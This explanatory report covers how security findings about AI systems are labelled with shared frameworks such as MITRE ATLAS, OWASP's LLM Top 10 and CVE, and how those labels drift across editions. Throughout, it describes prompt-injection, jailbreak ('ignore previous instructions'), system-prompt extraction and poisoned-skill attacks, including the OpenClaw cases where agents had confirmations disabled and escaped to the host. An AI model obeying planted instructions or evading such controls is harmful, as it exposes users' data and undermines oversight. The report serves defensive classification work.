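# Shared risk vocabularies for AI security findings

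## What a security finding is and why vendors label it with public frameworks

A security finding is a recorded claim that a system has a specific flaw or has come under a specific attack, together with the evidence for it. Findings come from automated scanners, monitoring products, incident investigators and red teams, the testers an organisation pays to attack its own systems. Many vendors label findings about AI systems with identifiers such as AML.T0051 or LLM07:2025. These identifiers come from public frameworks, which are published sets of named and defined categories for risks, attacks, weaknesses or controls. The labels are meant to preserve the finding's meaning when it moves from the product that made it to a downstream system, such as a ticket queue, a monitoring platform, an auditor's file or an insurer's questionnaire.

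### The parts of a finding

A hypothetical travel agency has an AI assistant that reads suppliers' invoices, looks up bookings and sends email. The assistant is an agent because it acts through tools as well as producing text. A tester submits an invoice containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the passenger list to an outside address, and the assistant sends it. This is prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. More specifically, it is indirect prompt injection, because the text came from a document the model read rather than from the person using the assistant.

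A full record of this has six parts. The affected system is the invoice assistant. The attack is the injection. The weakness, the defect that made the attack possible, is that the assistant treats text in documents as instructions and is allowed to email any address without a person's approval. The consequence is that passengers' details have left the company. The severity is a judgment that somebody has to make. The evidence is the invoice, the log of the assistant's actions and the email.

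Software formats for findings keep these parts separate. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for security records, has a class for detections, which Tenzir's *Detection Finding* reproduces. The class has separate fields for affected resources, attacks, vulnerabilities, impact, severity and evidence. A label usually fills only one of these fields, so even with a good label, a reader may not know what happened.

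Evidence is difficult to provide for AI systems because a language model may follow the hidden line on one attempt and ignore it on the next. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, point out that an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, applies only to one session and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. A count such as "seven of twenty attempts succeeded" is therefore better evidence than "the attack works".

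Suppose the travel agency runs two security tools. A scanner, which sends test attacks, reports "Hidden instructions in uploaded document", severity high. A monitor, which watches what the assistant does, reports "Customer data sent to unapproved recipient", severity critical. Both reports are right, but they describe the same flaw by different features, since the scanner's title names the attack and the monitor's names the consequence. A ticket queue that compares titles will open two tickets, two teams may start work, and the monthly report will count the flaw twice.

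### The older vocabularies and the AI ones

Security organisations gave the same flaw different names long before language models. In *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, Martin, Christey and Baker list the names that twelve organisations used in 1998 for a single flaw in phf, a web program that served as a phone book. CERT, the response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, called it CA-96.06.cgi_example_code, and IBM called it ERS-SVA-E01-1996:002.1. The names used by Cisco and the security company ISS differed only in whether "http" was capitalised, but a program looking for an exact match would still fail to link them.

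The remedy was CVE, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which the not-for-profit MITRE Corporation opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries. Each CVE identifier names one publicly known flaw, and the CVE Program's *About CVE* specifies one record per vulnerability. MITRE also keeps CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which lists types of weakness. Fasold, writing for MITRE, puts it at nearly 1,000 entries. In an example record in Datadog's *findings schema*, a flaw in the Apache Tomcat web server has one CVE identifier, CVE-2024-50379, and two CWE identifiers, because two types of weakness apply to it.

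ATT&CK, also from MITRE, catalogues how attackers behave. Its tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, and its techniques are the methods for achieving them. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, scores the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns that CVSS does not measure risk, since a severe flaw may matter very little on a machine that holds no data and connects to nothing.

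The AI vocabularies closely follow these frameworks. MITRE ATLAS applies ATT&CK's tactics and techniques to attacks on AI systems. OWASP, a non-profit security community known for its Top 10 list of risks to web applications, now publishes similar lists for applications of large language models (LLMs) and for agents. NIST's report AI 100-2 defines terms for attacks on machine learning.

| Vocabulary | Question | Example of an entry |
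|---|---|---|
| CVE | Which individual flaw is this? | CVE-1999-0067, the phf flaw |
| CWE | What type of weakness made it possible? | CWE-367, a race between checking a resource and using it |
| ATT&CK | What was the attacker's aim, and by what method? | Phishing, a technique |
| CVSS | How severe is the flaw? | A score from 0 to 10 |
| MITRE ATLAS | What was the aim and method of an attack on an AI system? | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection (as of mid-2025) |
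| OWASP Top 10 lists for LLM and agentic applications | Which of the listed critical risks is this? | LLM07:2025, System Prompt Leakage |
| NIST AI 100-2 | What is the term for this attack, given the type of system and the attacker's objective? | NISTAML.015, Indirect Prompt Injection (2025 edition) |

The AI vocabularies name general types of risk or attack, not individual flaws. AML.T0051, for example, applies to the travel agency's assistant and to every other system that an attacker has manipulated by the same method, so two findings with that label may describe the same flaw or unrelated ones. An individual flaw in an AI product can still receive a CVE identifier.

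CVE's designers deliberately left out classification. In *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures*, Baker, Christey and colleagues (1999) judged a taxonomy to be a difficult problem outside their scope, and credited the project's steady progress largely to that decision. They acknowledged that a bare list of names is much less useful by itself. ATLAS, the OWASP lists and NIST's terminology consist of the kind of classification that CVE omitted, so agreement on AI labels should be harder to reach than agreement on CVE names was.

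### Technical reasons for a common vocabulary

MITRE first wanted CVE because it was itself a customer of security vendors. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes an organisation that used scanners and intrusion detectors from many vendors and could not reliably tell when two of them had reported the same thing. For flaws in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, one scanner had 13 checks, CERT had 6 advisories, one database returned 20 entries and another returned 4. To work out how many distinct flaws there were, somebody had to read the descriptions, some of which were vague and some very long.

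Shared names let software merge duplicate records, but AI labels help less with this. If both of the travel agency's tools attach AML.T0051, the ticket queue can group the two records as a probable match, but confirming the match requires the affected system, the time and the evidence. If the monitor labels the data leak while the scanner labels the injection, the records stay separate.

Routing depends less on exact identity. A queue can send everything labelled as prompt injection to the team that runs the assistant, and everything labelled as a supply-chain risk to the people who approve outside components. The rule still works after a change of scanner if the new one uses the same framework. Shared labels also help with planning, according to Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy that recommends ATLAS for working out in advance how an attacker might proceed. In its experience, teams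 without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. It gives no examples, and teams can also treat a list of ten labels as a checkbox exercise.

A common list also lets people measure how much each product covers. When Baker and colleagues matched existing products to a draft of CVE with 663 entries, one tool covered 197 of them, or 30 percent, and another covered 270, or 41 percent. They wrote that such comparisons had been extremely difficult and slow before the draft existed. The percentages measure what each tool looks for, not how often it finds it. Coverage is an even weaker guide to detection when categories are as broad as those of the AI frameworks, because a product that catches one crude form of prompt injection can truthfully claim to address the category.

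### Commercial reasons

Coverage counts interest engineers, who want to find gaps, and sales departments, which want to make coverage claims. A coverage claim states that a product or test addresses some or all of a framework's categories. MITRE's *Process Approach* presents CWE partly as a way to make such claims. Vendors can state which weaknesses they look for, buyers can compare the statements, and governments and companies can write them into contracts. Martin, in *Being Explicit About Security Weaknesses*, calls CWE a measuring stick for tools and services. Public lists are now used in the same way for AI security products. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a plan for testing these products, uses the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list as its reference for coverage.

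Once buyers ask for a label, a vendor needs it whether or not it improves the product. Martin and colleagues list the use of CVE in purchasing requirements as one of the project's five areas of work, and CVE's organisers planned a process to check vendors' claims of compatibility. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) reported that security companies announced compatible products as soon as the list appeared.

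Auditors are the other audience for these labels. HackerOne, which sells security testing, now automatically labels its AI findings with categories from OWASP, ATLAS and NIST. Gautam, writing for the company in *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, argues that boards and regulators expect structured reports, while security teams produce technical ones, and that staff reconcile the two by hand in spreadsheets. This is plausible, but the article is a product announcement and gives no data on whether labelled findings get fixed sooner. To add urgency, Gautam cites an August 2026 deadline for the duties on high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. The EU has since moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

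A public label also makes a finding seem more credible, because a finding filed under a MITRE or NIST category looks less like the opinion of a company with something to sell. Cisco's *The AI security and safety taxonomy*, a page promoting its AI Defense product, advertises mappings to standards that Cisco says it helped to develop alongside NIST, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP. But the public bodies have not examined the findings or the vendors' choice of labels. Gautam acknowledges that his company's mappings are not regulatory certification and do not guarantee compliance.

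The commercial motive also explains why vendors use public frameworks instead of the best private one. Few companies would want to print a rival's category names on their own reports. In 1999 the ISS database was among the most complete lists of flaws available, but ISS held the copyright and others could not freely distribute it. Mann and Christey concluded that a common list had to be "politically" shareable, and that it might need a single neutral authority to settle conflicts between competing interests.

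### The arithmetic of translation

Suppose ten vocabularies are in use and somebody wants to translate any of them into any other. The tool for this is a crosswalk, a table that states which categories of one framework correspond to which categories of another. Each of the ten vocabularies has nine partners, which makes 90, but every crosswalk serves two vocabularies, so the total is 45. For *n* vocabularies it is

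*n*(*n* − 1) / 2,

the formula that Mann and Christey used to argue for CVE. If each vocabulary instead maps to one common reference, ten crosswalks are enough. (Nine, if the reference is itself one of the ten.) An eleventh vocabulary adds ten crosswalks under the pairwise arrangement and only one under the other. The saving appears only with numbers: three vocabularies need three crosswalks either way.

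A common reference also reduces upkeep, except when the reference itself changes. When one of the ten vocabularies changes, somebody has to revise nine crosswalks if they are pairwise, but only one if each vocabulary maps to the common reference. When the common reference changes, all ten crosswalks to it need revision. Version pinning, or recording the edition each label came from, at least shows which crosswalks are out of date.

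All of this assumes that the common reference can express the meaning of each vocabulary's terms. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) shows what happens when it cannot. The paper sorts attacks on AI into eleven types and maps them to entries in ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2. Its list was not designed for translating between the two frameworks, but it can be used that way. Its "Prompt Injection" type corresponds to four ATLAS techniques and six NIST entries. One of those techniques is AML.T0056, Extract LLM System Prompt (a system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model). A direct crosswalk could pair this technique with NISTAML.035, Prompt Extraction, which is nearly the same idea. Translated through "Prompt Injection", it maps to all six NIST entries, including Compromising Connected Resources. The paper's "Adversarial Fine-tuning" type has no counterpart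 in either framework, so a finding of that type cannot be translated into either.

Mann and Christey foresaw this and called it loss of precision. They expected that entries would rarely match one to one, and proposed recording whether one entry equals another, subsumes it (includes it and more) or only intersects it. Equality carries over from one crosswalk to the next, so if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Subsumption also carries over if it runs in the same direction. Intersection does not, because A and C may have nothing in common even if both overlap with B. Mann and Christey accepted the loss because the alternative was many pairwise tables that nobody was maintaining.

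The bargain may not be as good for AI. CVE only had to show that two records concerned the same flaw. A common reference for AI findings has to describe types of attack, weakness and harm, and vendors already complain that the candidates are too narrow. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that ATLAS, NIST AI 100-2 and the OWASP lists cover only slices of the problem. Cisco had an interest in making this complaint because it was introducing its own taxonomy, but others had made a similar complaint about ordinary software security. Wu, Bojanova and Yesha argued in *They Know Your Weaknesses* that CWE was not accurate or precise enough to serve as a common language, and CWE has hundreds of entries, while each OWASP list has ten.

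### Three kinds of consistency

"Consistent labelling" can mean that two records carry the same label, that everyone who uses the label means the same thing by it, or that different people choose the same label for the same finding. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

Matching names are the easiest kind of match to check, because a program can compare two identifiers character by character. The editions must match too. LLM07:2025 includes its year, but AML.T0051 does not, so a careful record needs a separate field for the ATLAS edition.

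Differences in meaning are harder to notice because the records look alike. In CVSS, for example, "severity" describes how serious a flaw is, while in the OCSF format, a finding's normalised severity measures the effort and expense of managing and resolving it. A program can copy "high" from one record to another without error, and the reader will still misunderstand what the sender meant.

Choosing a label requires judgement. Dreadnode, which sells software for attacking AI models in tests, documents an attack that tries to make a model disclose its system prompt. The software automatically tags the resulting findings with LLM07:2025 and with AML.T0051.000, direct prompt injection. An analyst with the same evidence could reasonably pick AML.T0056, Extract LLM System Prompt. Both ATLAS labels are valid because AML.T0051.000 describes how the attacker got in and AML.T0056 describes what the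 attacker took. Better definitions might reduce such differences, but measuring how common they are requires giving the same findings to several analysts or products and counting how often the labels agree.

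## MITRE ATLAS and the OpenClaw investigation

Both competing labels for Dreadnode's system-prompt attack come from MITRE ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. Several ATLAS labels are often correct for one finding, because each step of an attack has its own identifier.

### How ATLAS divides an attack

The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, such as Initial Access (getting in) and Exfiltration (taking data out). The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover reaching a model and preparing an attack on it. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS also includes defensive measures, called mitigations, and case studies that match the steps of a real or demonstrated attack to techniques.

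The identifier shows what type of entry it belongs to. AML.TA0010 is a tactic, AML.T0051 a technique, AML.T0051.001 a sub-technique, AML.M0024 a mitigation and AML.CS0048 a case study. In the July 2026 edition, the travel agency's doctored invoice could take five technique labels:

| Step | Label (ATLAS 2026.07) | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice enters through a channel open to outsiders | AML.T0093, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Demonstrated |
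| White text hides the instruction from staff | AML.T0068, LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Demonstrated |
| The assistant follows the instruction | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Demonstrated |
| The assistant uses its email tool for the attacker | AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation | Demonstrated |
| The passenger list leaves by email | AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Realized |

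A scanner that attaches only the third label and an analyst who attaches all five are both right. None of the five labels describes the weakness, which is that the assistant can email any address. The closest ATLAS entry is a mitigation, Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data. ATLAS techniques describe what an adversary does, so none obviously fits an agent that causes damage without an adversary. This focus on attacks is part of the narrowness that Cisco complained about.

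MITRE distributes this data as a file in YAML, a text format that people and programs can read. The data is also available in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

### The entry for AML.T0051

The entry for LLM Prompt Injection in MITRE's file has ten fields. Four identify it: the name, the identifier, the object type ("technique") and a long unique string that databases can use as a key.

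ATLAS defines prompt injection broadly, as input that makes a language model act in unintended ways, and lists three sub-techniques. Besides Indirect injection (AML.T0051.001), these are Direct injection (AML.T0051.000), in which the attacker types the prompt as a user, and Triggered injection (AML.T0051.002), in which the prompt takes effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the victim's systems.

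The definition of Direct injection overlaps with that of AML.T0054, LLM Jailbreak, which covers ways of making a model override its safeguards. The first strategy in the jailbreak entry is to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, and the Direct injection entry includes misusing the model to generate harmful content. A tester who gets forbidden text out of a chatbot by telling it to ignore its instructions could justify either label.

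The references field is empty, so the entry cites no incident to support its claims. Two date fields show that the entry was created on 25 October 2023 and last changed on 27 May 2026. Most techniques in the file have the same last-change date, which suggests a bulk edit, so the definition itself may not have changed then. The platforms field contains Generative AI and Agentic AI. Other techniques have Predictive AI, for models that classify or forecast, or Enterprise, for ordinary company computing. The tenth field, maturity, has the value Realized.

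The entry has no field for the tactic. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS entries, puts the technique under Execution, and MITRE does the same in its OpenClaw report. But ATLAS defines Execution as running malicious code, and a prompt injection may contain no code. MITRE also describes the technique as a possible route for initial access. An analyst who has only the entry could reasonably record a different tactic.

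The entry has no link to a defence either. PromptRiskDB adds one link, to AI Telemetry Logging, which may help someone notice an attack but does not block it. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, has a page for the *Direct* form, but the page does not yet connect the technique to any of the digital artifacts that D3FEND uses to relate attacks to defences.

### What the maturity levels measure

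MITRE introduced the maturity field in version 5.0.0, in September 2025. It records the strongest evidence that a technique works, and the changelog, MITRE's *Updates* (2025), defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team exercise or a demonstration has shown that it is effective on a realistic system that uses AI.
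- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The level applies to the technique in general. A proven flaw in a bank's chatbot may fall under a technique that is only Feasible, and a Realized technique may fail against the system being assessed. The level also doesn't measure frequency, since one real incident is enough for Realized.

The maturity value also depends on how precisely an analyst labels a finding. AML.T0051 is Realized, but its Indirect sub-technique is only Demonstrated, so the more exact label for the travel agency's finding makes it look less urgent. The July 2026 file also has two entries for obtaining a system prompt. AML.T0056, Extract LLM System Prompt, is Feasible, while AML.T0069.002, System Prompt, is Demonstrated. The ATLAS website now lets users filter techniques by maturity, and a user who hides the Feasible ones will see only the second of these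 entries, although the attacker obtains the same text in both cases.

### The four OpenClaw cases

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks across a user's applications without continuous human oversight. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four cases from the previous sixteen days.

In the first (AML.CS0048), a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet, obtained credentials for connected services from the agent's configuration, and used the chat interface to take full control of the container the agent ran in. In the second (AML.CS0049), researchers published a poisoned skill, an add-on containing a hidden malicious prompt, in a public registry, where it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. The third (AML.CS0050) was a software vulnerability, CVE-2026-25253, that could give an attacker control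 of a user's computer after a single click on a malicious link. In the fourth (AML.CS0051), the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent and let an attacker control it remotely.

All four were researchers' findings, although MITRE's report calls them incidents. *OpenClaw attacks* (2026), by Adversa AI, which offers a security tool for OpenClaw, describes them as "four confirmed attack cases". A reader could easily believe that criminals had carried them out.

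MITRE matched the behaviour in the accounts to techniques, grouped the techniques by tactic and looked for mitigations. In the one-click case, the victim follows a link, which is User Execution: Malicious Link, under the Execution tactic. The attacker then changes the agent's settings so that it no longer asks the user for confirmation, which is Modify AI Agent Configuration, under Defense Evasion. Finally, commands run on the computer instead of inside the agent's isolated environment, which is Escape to Host, under Privilege Escalation.

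One behaviour can receive several labels. MITRE's table uses the same sentence, about outside content injecting instructions that the agent carries out, to explain three techniques. Two of them, prompt infiltration through a public-facing application and Drive-by Compromise, describe how the text arrives. The third, LLM Prompt Injection, describes what the text does to the model.

MITRE identified direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and modifying an agent's configuration as common techniques. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls such techniques chokepoints on which adversaries rely, but the investigation's four cases are too few to support that claim. Researchers also chose which cases to work on, and tool use will recur in almost any attack on an agent because agents act through tools. These techniques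 are sensible places to start looking for defences, but the investigation does not show how often attackers use them.

The technique labels did make it possible to compare four cases that look like separate problems when described in prose: an exposed control panel, a bad add-on, a malicious link and a hostile web page. With the labels, a defender can see which steps the attacks share and ask whether one control would interrupt several of them. MITRE lists human approval and restrictions on tool use among the available mitigations. For three techniques, however, the table's mitigation column has only "Still Under Investigation". One of the three is Modify AI Agent Configuration, which MITRE had just singled out as common.

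Much of the investigation's practical information is in its prose rather than its ATLAS labels. An owner who wants to fix the one-click flaw needs the CVE identifier and the affected versions, which no ATLAS label contains. The exposed control panels were a configuration mistake, and MITRE had to describe weaknesses of this kind in prose in a separate column.

MITRE also printed technique names without their ID numbers. The technique it called "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application" appears in the July 2026 file as "Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application", AML.T0093. A program that compares names can't match the two, though a person can guess that they are the same technique.

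The report describes seven techniques as new and "unique to OpenClaw", without marking which ones they are. It also describes all the techniques as already demonstrated or used elsewhere. Both statements can be true only if "new" means new to ATLAS. For example, Escape to Host has a creation date of 30 January 2026 in the ATLAS file, but its entry refers to an existing ATT&CK technique, T1611.

OpenClaw's draft *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* has since described threats to the agent and its skill marketplace in the same ATLAS terms, so the project's developers can compare their list directly with MITRE's.

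### Growth and monthly editions

ATLAS had 30 techniques when it launched in June 2021, according to MITRE (2021). The changelog for version 5.0.0 gives 66. Most published totals for later editions come from other organisations. Vectra AI, a security vendor, gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, and LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives the same number for version 5.4.0. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archive copy drawn from MITRE's data, has 101 techniques for May 2026. In August, EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gave a total of 170.

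| Edition | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0, June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 | MITRE |
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 | MITRE |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 (doubtful) | – | – | Vectra AI |
| 5.4.0, February 2026 | 16 | 84 (doubtful) | 56 | 42 | LatticeFlow AI |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | 101 | – | – | AICSR |
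| August 2026 | 16 | 170 (probably includes sub-techniques) | – | 57 | EC-Council |

The two totals of 84 are hard to reconcile. The July 2026 file lists six techniques with creation dates between 24 December 2025 and 30 January 2026, after version 5.1.0 and before or around 5.4.0. The total could have stayed at 84 only if MITRE removed as many techniques as it added. Adding the file's newer techniques to September's total of 66 gives 75 by early November, 81 by the end of November and 87 by the end of January.

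This check is not conclusive, because the sum would omit any techniques that MITRE later deleted, and creation dates do not always match releases. For example, the September 2025 changelog already includes Triggered injection, although its creation date in the file is 4 November. The safest comparison is between 66 techniques in September 2025 and 101 in May 2026, an increase of about half in eight months.

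Much of this growth came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with member companies in 2024. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project also helped produce the OpenClaw report, the first in a planned series of rapid responses, and moved ATLAS to monthly releases, while ATT&CK gets a major release about twice a year (MITRE, *Version History*).

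Frequent releases allow MITRE to name a new attack while defenders are still learning about it. The February investigation put poisoned skills under a broad supply-chain technique. By the end of March, ATLAS had AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning, which explicitly covers skills. In July, MITRE divided it into three sub-techniques and clarified its boundary with AML.T0099, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. AML.T0110 applies when the tool itself is malicious or compromised, and AML.T0099 applies when a harmless tool returns bad data. The new definitions are better, but an analyst would probably label the same poisoned skill differently in August than in February.

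A product that stores ATLAS labels needs to keep more than the technique number. AML.T0053 kept its number when MITRE renamed it from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation, so a dashboard that looks up the current name will show an old finding about a compromised plugin under a name its author didn't choose. Even small name changes require updates in other products. MISP, a platform for sharing threat information, had to update its stored copy when "ML" became "AI" in the name of AML.T0040. The July file also has no entry for AML.T0058 or AML.T0104, although MITRE has used the numbers on either side of each. If a stored finding carries either missing number, the product has no name to display.

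Crosswalks also need to be checked more often. If ten vocabularies map to ATLAS, monthly editions can require 120 checks a year, compared with 20 for a framework that changes twice a year. The checks are necessary even though most would find little to change.

The July file gives 27 May 2026 as the date of the collection's last change, but several of its techniques were changed on 31 July. A program that relies on the collection's date would skip the update, so it should compare edition numbers instead. Field names have also changed. For example, created_date in older copies is created-date in the current file, and software written for one may fail on the other.

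Some entries contain errors that a slower review might have caught. A June 2026 entry on stolen web cookies links to AML.T0103 for the theft, but that ID belongs to Deploy AI Agent. A product that follows links automatically would send users to an unrelated technique.

### Zenity and the agent techniques

Many of the labels in the OpenClaw report date from ATLAS version 5.0.0. MITRE worked on agent techniques for that version with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. MITRE's changelog lists seven new techniques and eight new sub-techniques, for a total of 15. Vectra AI counts 14, possibly because it leaves out Triggered injection.

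Zenity's help was useful because a company that protects agents for customers may notice attack methods long before they reach the academic literature, and its staff know how these products fail. Five of the seven new techniques appeared in MITRE's OpenClaw table four months later, including Modify AI Agent Configuration and AI Agent Context Poisoning, which covers malicious instructions planted in an agent's memory or conversation. Without these techniques, the investigators would have had to invent categories during a rapid response or use much broader ones.

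A vendor can influence the list that customers will later use to judge its product. It can benefit without proposing anything false, by dividing the attacks it detects into many entries while other attacks remain in one broad category. Version 5.0.0 had 112 techniques and sub-techniques, so a product that addressed only the 15 new ones could claim to cover 13 percent of ATLAS. Four of those 15, one technique and three sub-techniques, cover ways to discover an agent's configuration. That division may be useful to defenders, but it also makes a coverage claim look larger.

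The maturity field is a partial safeguard. In the July 2026 file, 14 of the 15 entries are Demonstrated and one, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, is Realized, so none rests on laboratory research alone. But a red team exercise is enough for an entry to count as Demonstrated, and vendors run those exercises themselves.

Secure AI's membership is another check. The 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank include security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, but also five banks, a hospital group and other organisations that buy security products. Buyers have reason to object to categories that exist mainly to make a product look good. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) also announced an independent advisory council, but for ATT&CK, not ATLAS.

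There is no public evidence that Zenity distorted the categories, and the OpenClaw cases suggest that its contribution was useful. But outsiders cannot easily check this, because an ATLAS entry has no field for its contributor. Adding one would take little work and let buyers see when a vendor's coverage claim is based on categories it helped write.

### Choosing between ATLAS and ATT&CK

ATLAS accepts more kinds of evidence for its techniques than ATT&CK does. MITRE describes ATT&CK as based on real-world observations. According to the ATLAS self-description reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS*, ATLAS also accepts realistic demonstrations by red teams. Its Feasible level extends to academic research. A new attack on an AI system can therefore have an ATLAS label well before it would qualify for ATT&CK.

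ATT&CK and ATLAS now overlap in subject matter. ATT&CK v20, released on 13 October 2026, added what MITRE's *Updates* (2026) calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", along with a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure. ATLAS also includes attacks in which AI is only the attacker's tool and the victim need not use AI at all. For example, AML.T0102, Generate Malicious Commands, cites the hacking group APT28, whose malware obtained commands from a hosted language model.

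Analysts can label each step of an attack by what made it succeed. If the step depended on the behaviour of a model or agent, as prompt injection does, ATLAS is the better choice. If an attacker used a chatbot to write a convincing email and then broke into an ordinary network, the label belongs in ATT&CK, where the company's security team will look for it. Many attacks on agents include both kinds of step and need both frameworks. In the one-click OpenClaw case, an analyst could use ATLAS for the changed agent settings and ATT&CK's T1611 for the escape to the host computer.

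Organisations do not yet follow a common rule for mapping security findings to techniques. A report on OpenClaw by Aviatrix, a cloud security company, includes CVE-2026-25253 and lists five ATT&CK techniques, among them Phishing and Valid Accounts. None of the five appears in MITRE's table for OpenClaw.

Many ATLAS entries reference an ATT&CK counterpart, but these references are an incomplete crosswalk because they give only an identifier and a web address, without the type of match that Mann and Christey wanted mappings to record. For example, ATLAS's Search Open Technical Databases and its narrower sub-technique, Pre-Print Repositories, both point to T1596, and they cannot both be equal to it.

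Some of ATLAS's references to ATT&CK are also out of date. In April 2026, ATT&CK v19 split Defense Evasion into Stealth, which kept the identifier TA0005, and Defense Impairment, TA0112. SCYTHE, a security vendor, explains that Stealth is about hiding and Defense Impairment is about breaking the defender's ability to detect an attack. ATLAS 2026.07 still has Defense Evasion and links it to TA0005. MITRE put Modify AI Agent Configuration under Defense Evasion because an attacker can use it to disable security features, which sounds more like impairment than stealth. A program that follows the link would file the technique under Stealth instead of Defense Impairment.

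The same release made Impersonation a sub-technique of a new entry, T1684, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). ATLAS still refers to it by its old number, T1656. An analyst who adds an ATT&CK label to an ATLAS finding should therefore look up the label in the current ATT&CK edition and record the editions of both ATT&CK and ATLAS.

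## The 2026 renumbering of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications lists the ten risks that its contributors consider most critical in applications built on language models. The number in each code is the risk's rank, with LLM01 as the top risk, so a risk's code changes when its rank does. This makes the codes less stable than the numbers of MITRE's ATLAS techniques, which usually stay the same when a technique is renamed.

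OWASP is neither a regulator nor a standards body, and its lists have no legal force. But Respan (2026), which sells tests for AI agents, observes that auditors and enterprise buyers treat the lists as a baseline. A new ranking therefore disrupts questionnaires, contracts and test suites that OWASP doesn't maintain.

### Eight codes with new meanings

The list has had three editions. The first appeared in 2023, OWASP (2024) announced the 2025 edition in November 2024, and OWASP (2026) released the 2026 edition in August 2026.

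| Risk (2026 name) | 2023 code | 2025 code | 2026 code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Excessive Agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Supply Chain | LLM05 | LLM03 | LLM04 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | LLM03 | LLM04 | LLM05 |
| Unbounded Consumption | LLM04 | LLM10 | LLM06 |
| Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM09 | LLM07 |
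| Hidden Context Exposure (System Prompt Leakage in 2025) | – | LLM07 | LLM08 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | LLM08 | LLM09 |
| Improper Output Handling | LLM02 | LLM05 | LLM10 |

Eight of the ten risks changed numbers between the 2025 and 2026 editions, and every code from LLM03 to LLM10 now refers to a different risk. LLM05 referred to supply-chain vulnerabilities in the 2023 edition, Improper Output Handling in 2025, and Data and Model Poisoning in 2026.

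Many people and products leave out the year and write LLM05 instead of LLM05:2026.

Suppose a company's dashboard shows 40 findings marked "LLM05", 25 from a tool that uses the 2025 edition and 15 from a tool that uses the 2026 edition. The first 25 are cases of Improper Output Handling, in which an application passes a model's output to a browser, database or other component without checking it. The other 15 are cases of Data and Model Poisoning, in which someone has tampered with the data that a model learns from or retrieves. If the dashboard sends everything marked LLM05 to the web developers, they will receive 15 findings that should go to whoever manages the data.

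The total also leaves findings out. The first tool files poisoning under LLM04, and the second files output handling under LLM10. If there are six of the former and nine of the latter, the correct counts are:

| Tool | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the 2025 edition | 25 (LLM05:2025) | 6 (LLM04:2025) |
| Uses the 2026 edition | 9 (LLM10:2026) | 15 (LLM05:2026) |
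| Total | 34 | 21 |

This correction is easy if every record includes the edition, because a program can then translate the codes with a ten-row lookup table. Respan recommends recording the edition for this reason, and OWASP specifies the editions of outside frameworks in the list's appendix of mappings. PyPI's *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, names the 2025 edition beside its LLM codes.

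If a finding cites a code without the edition year, the finding's date doesn't reliably show which edition was used. Eric (2026) found in a Taiwanese blog post, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, that OWASP's landing page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 5 and 12 August, although the new edition was already on another page of the site. A vendor that checked the landing page on either date could have adopted the old codes in good faith. In September, a page by the security company CrowdStrike still explained the 2023 edition.

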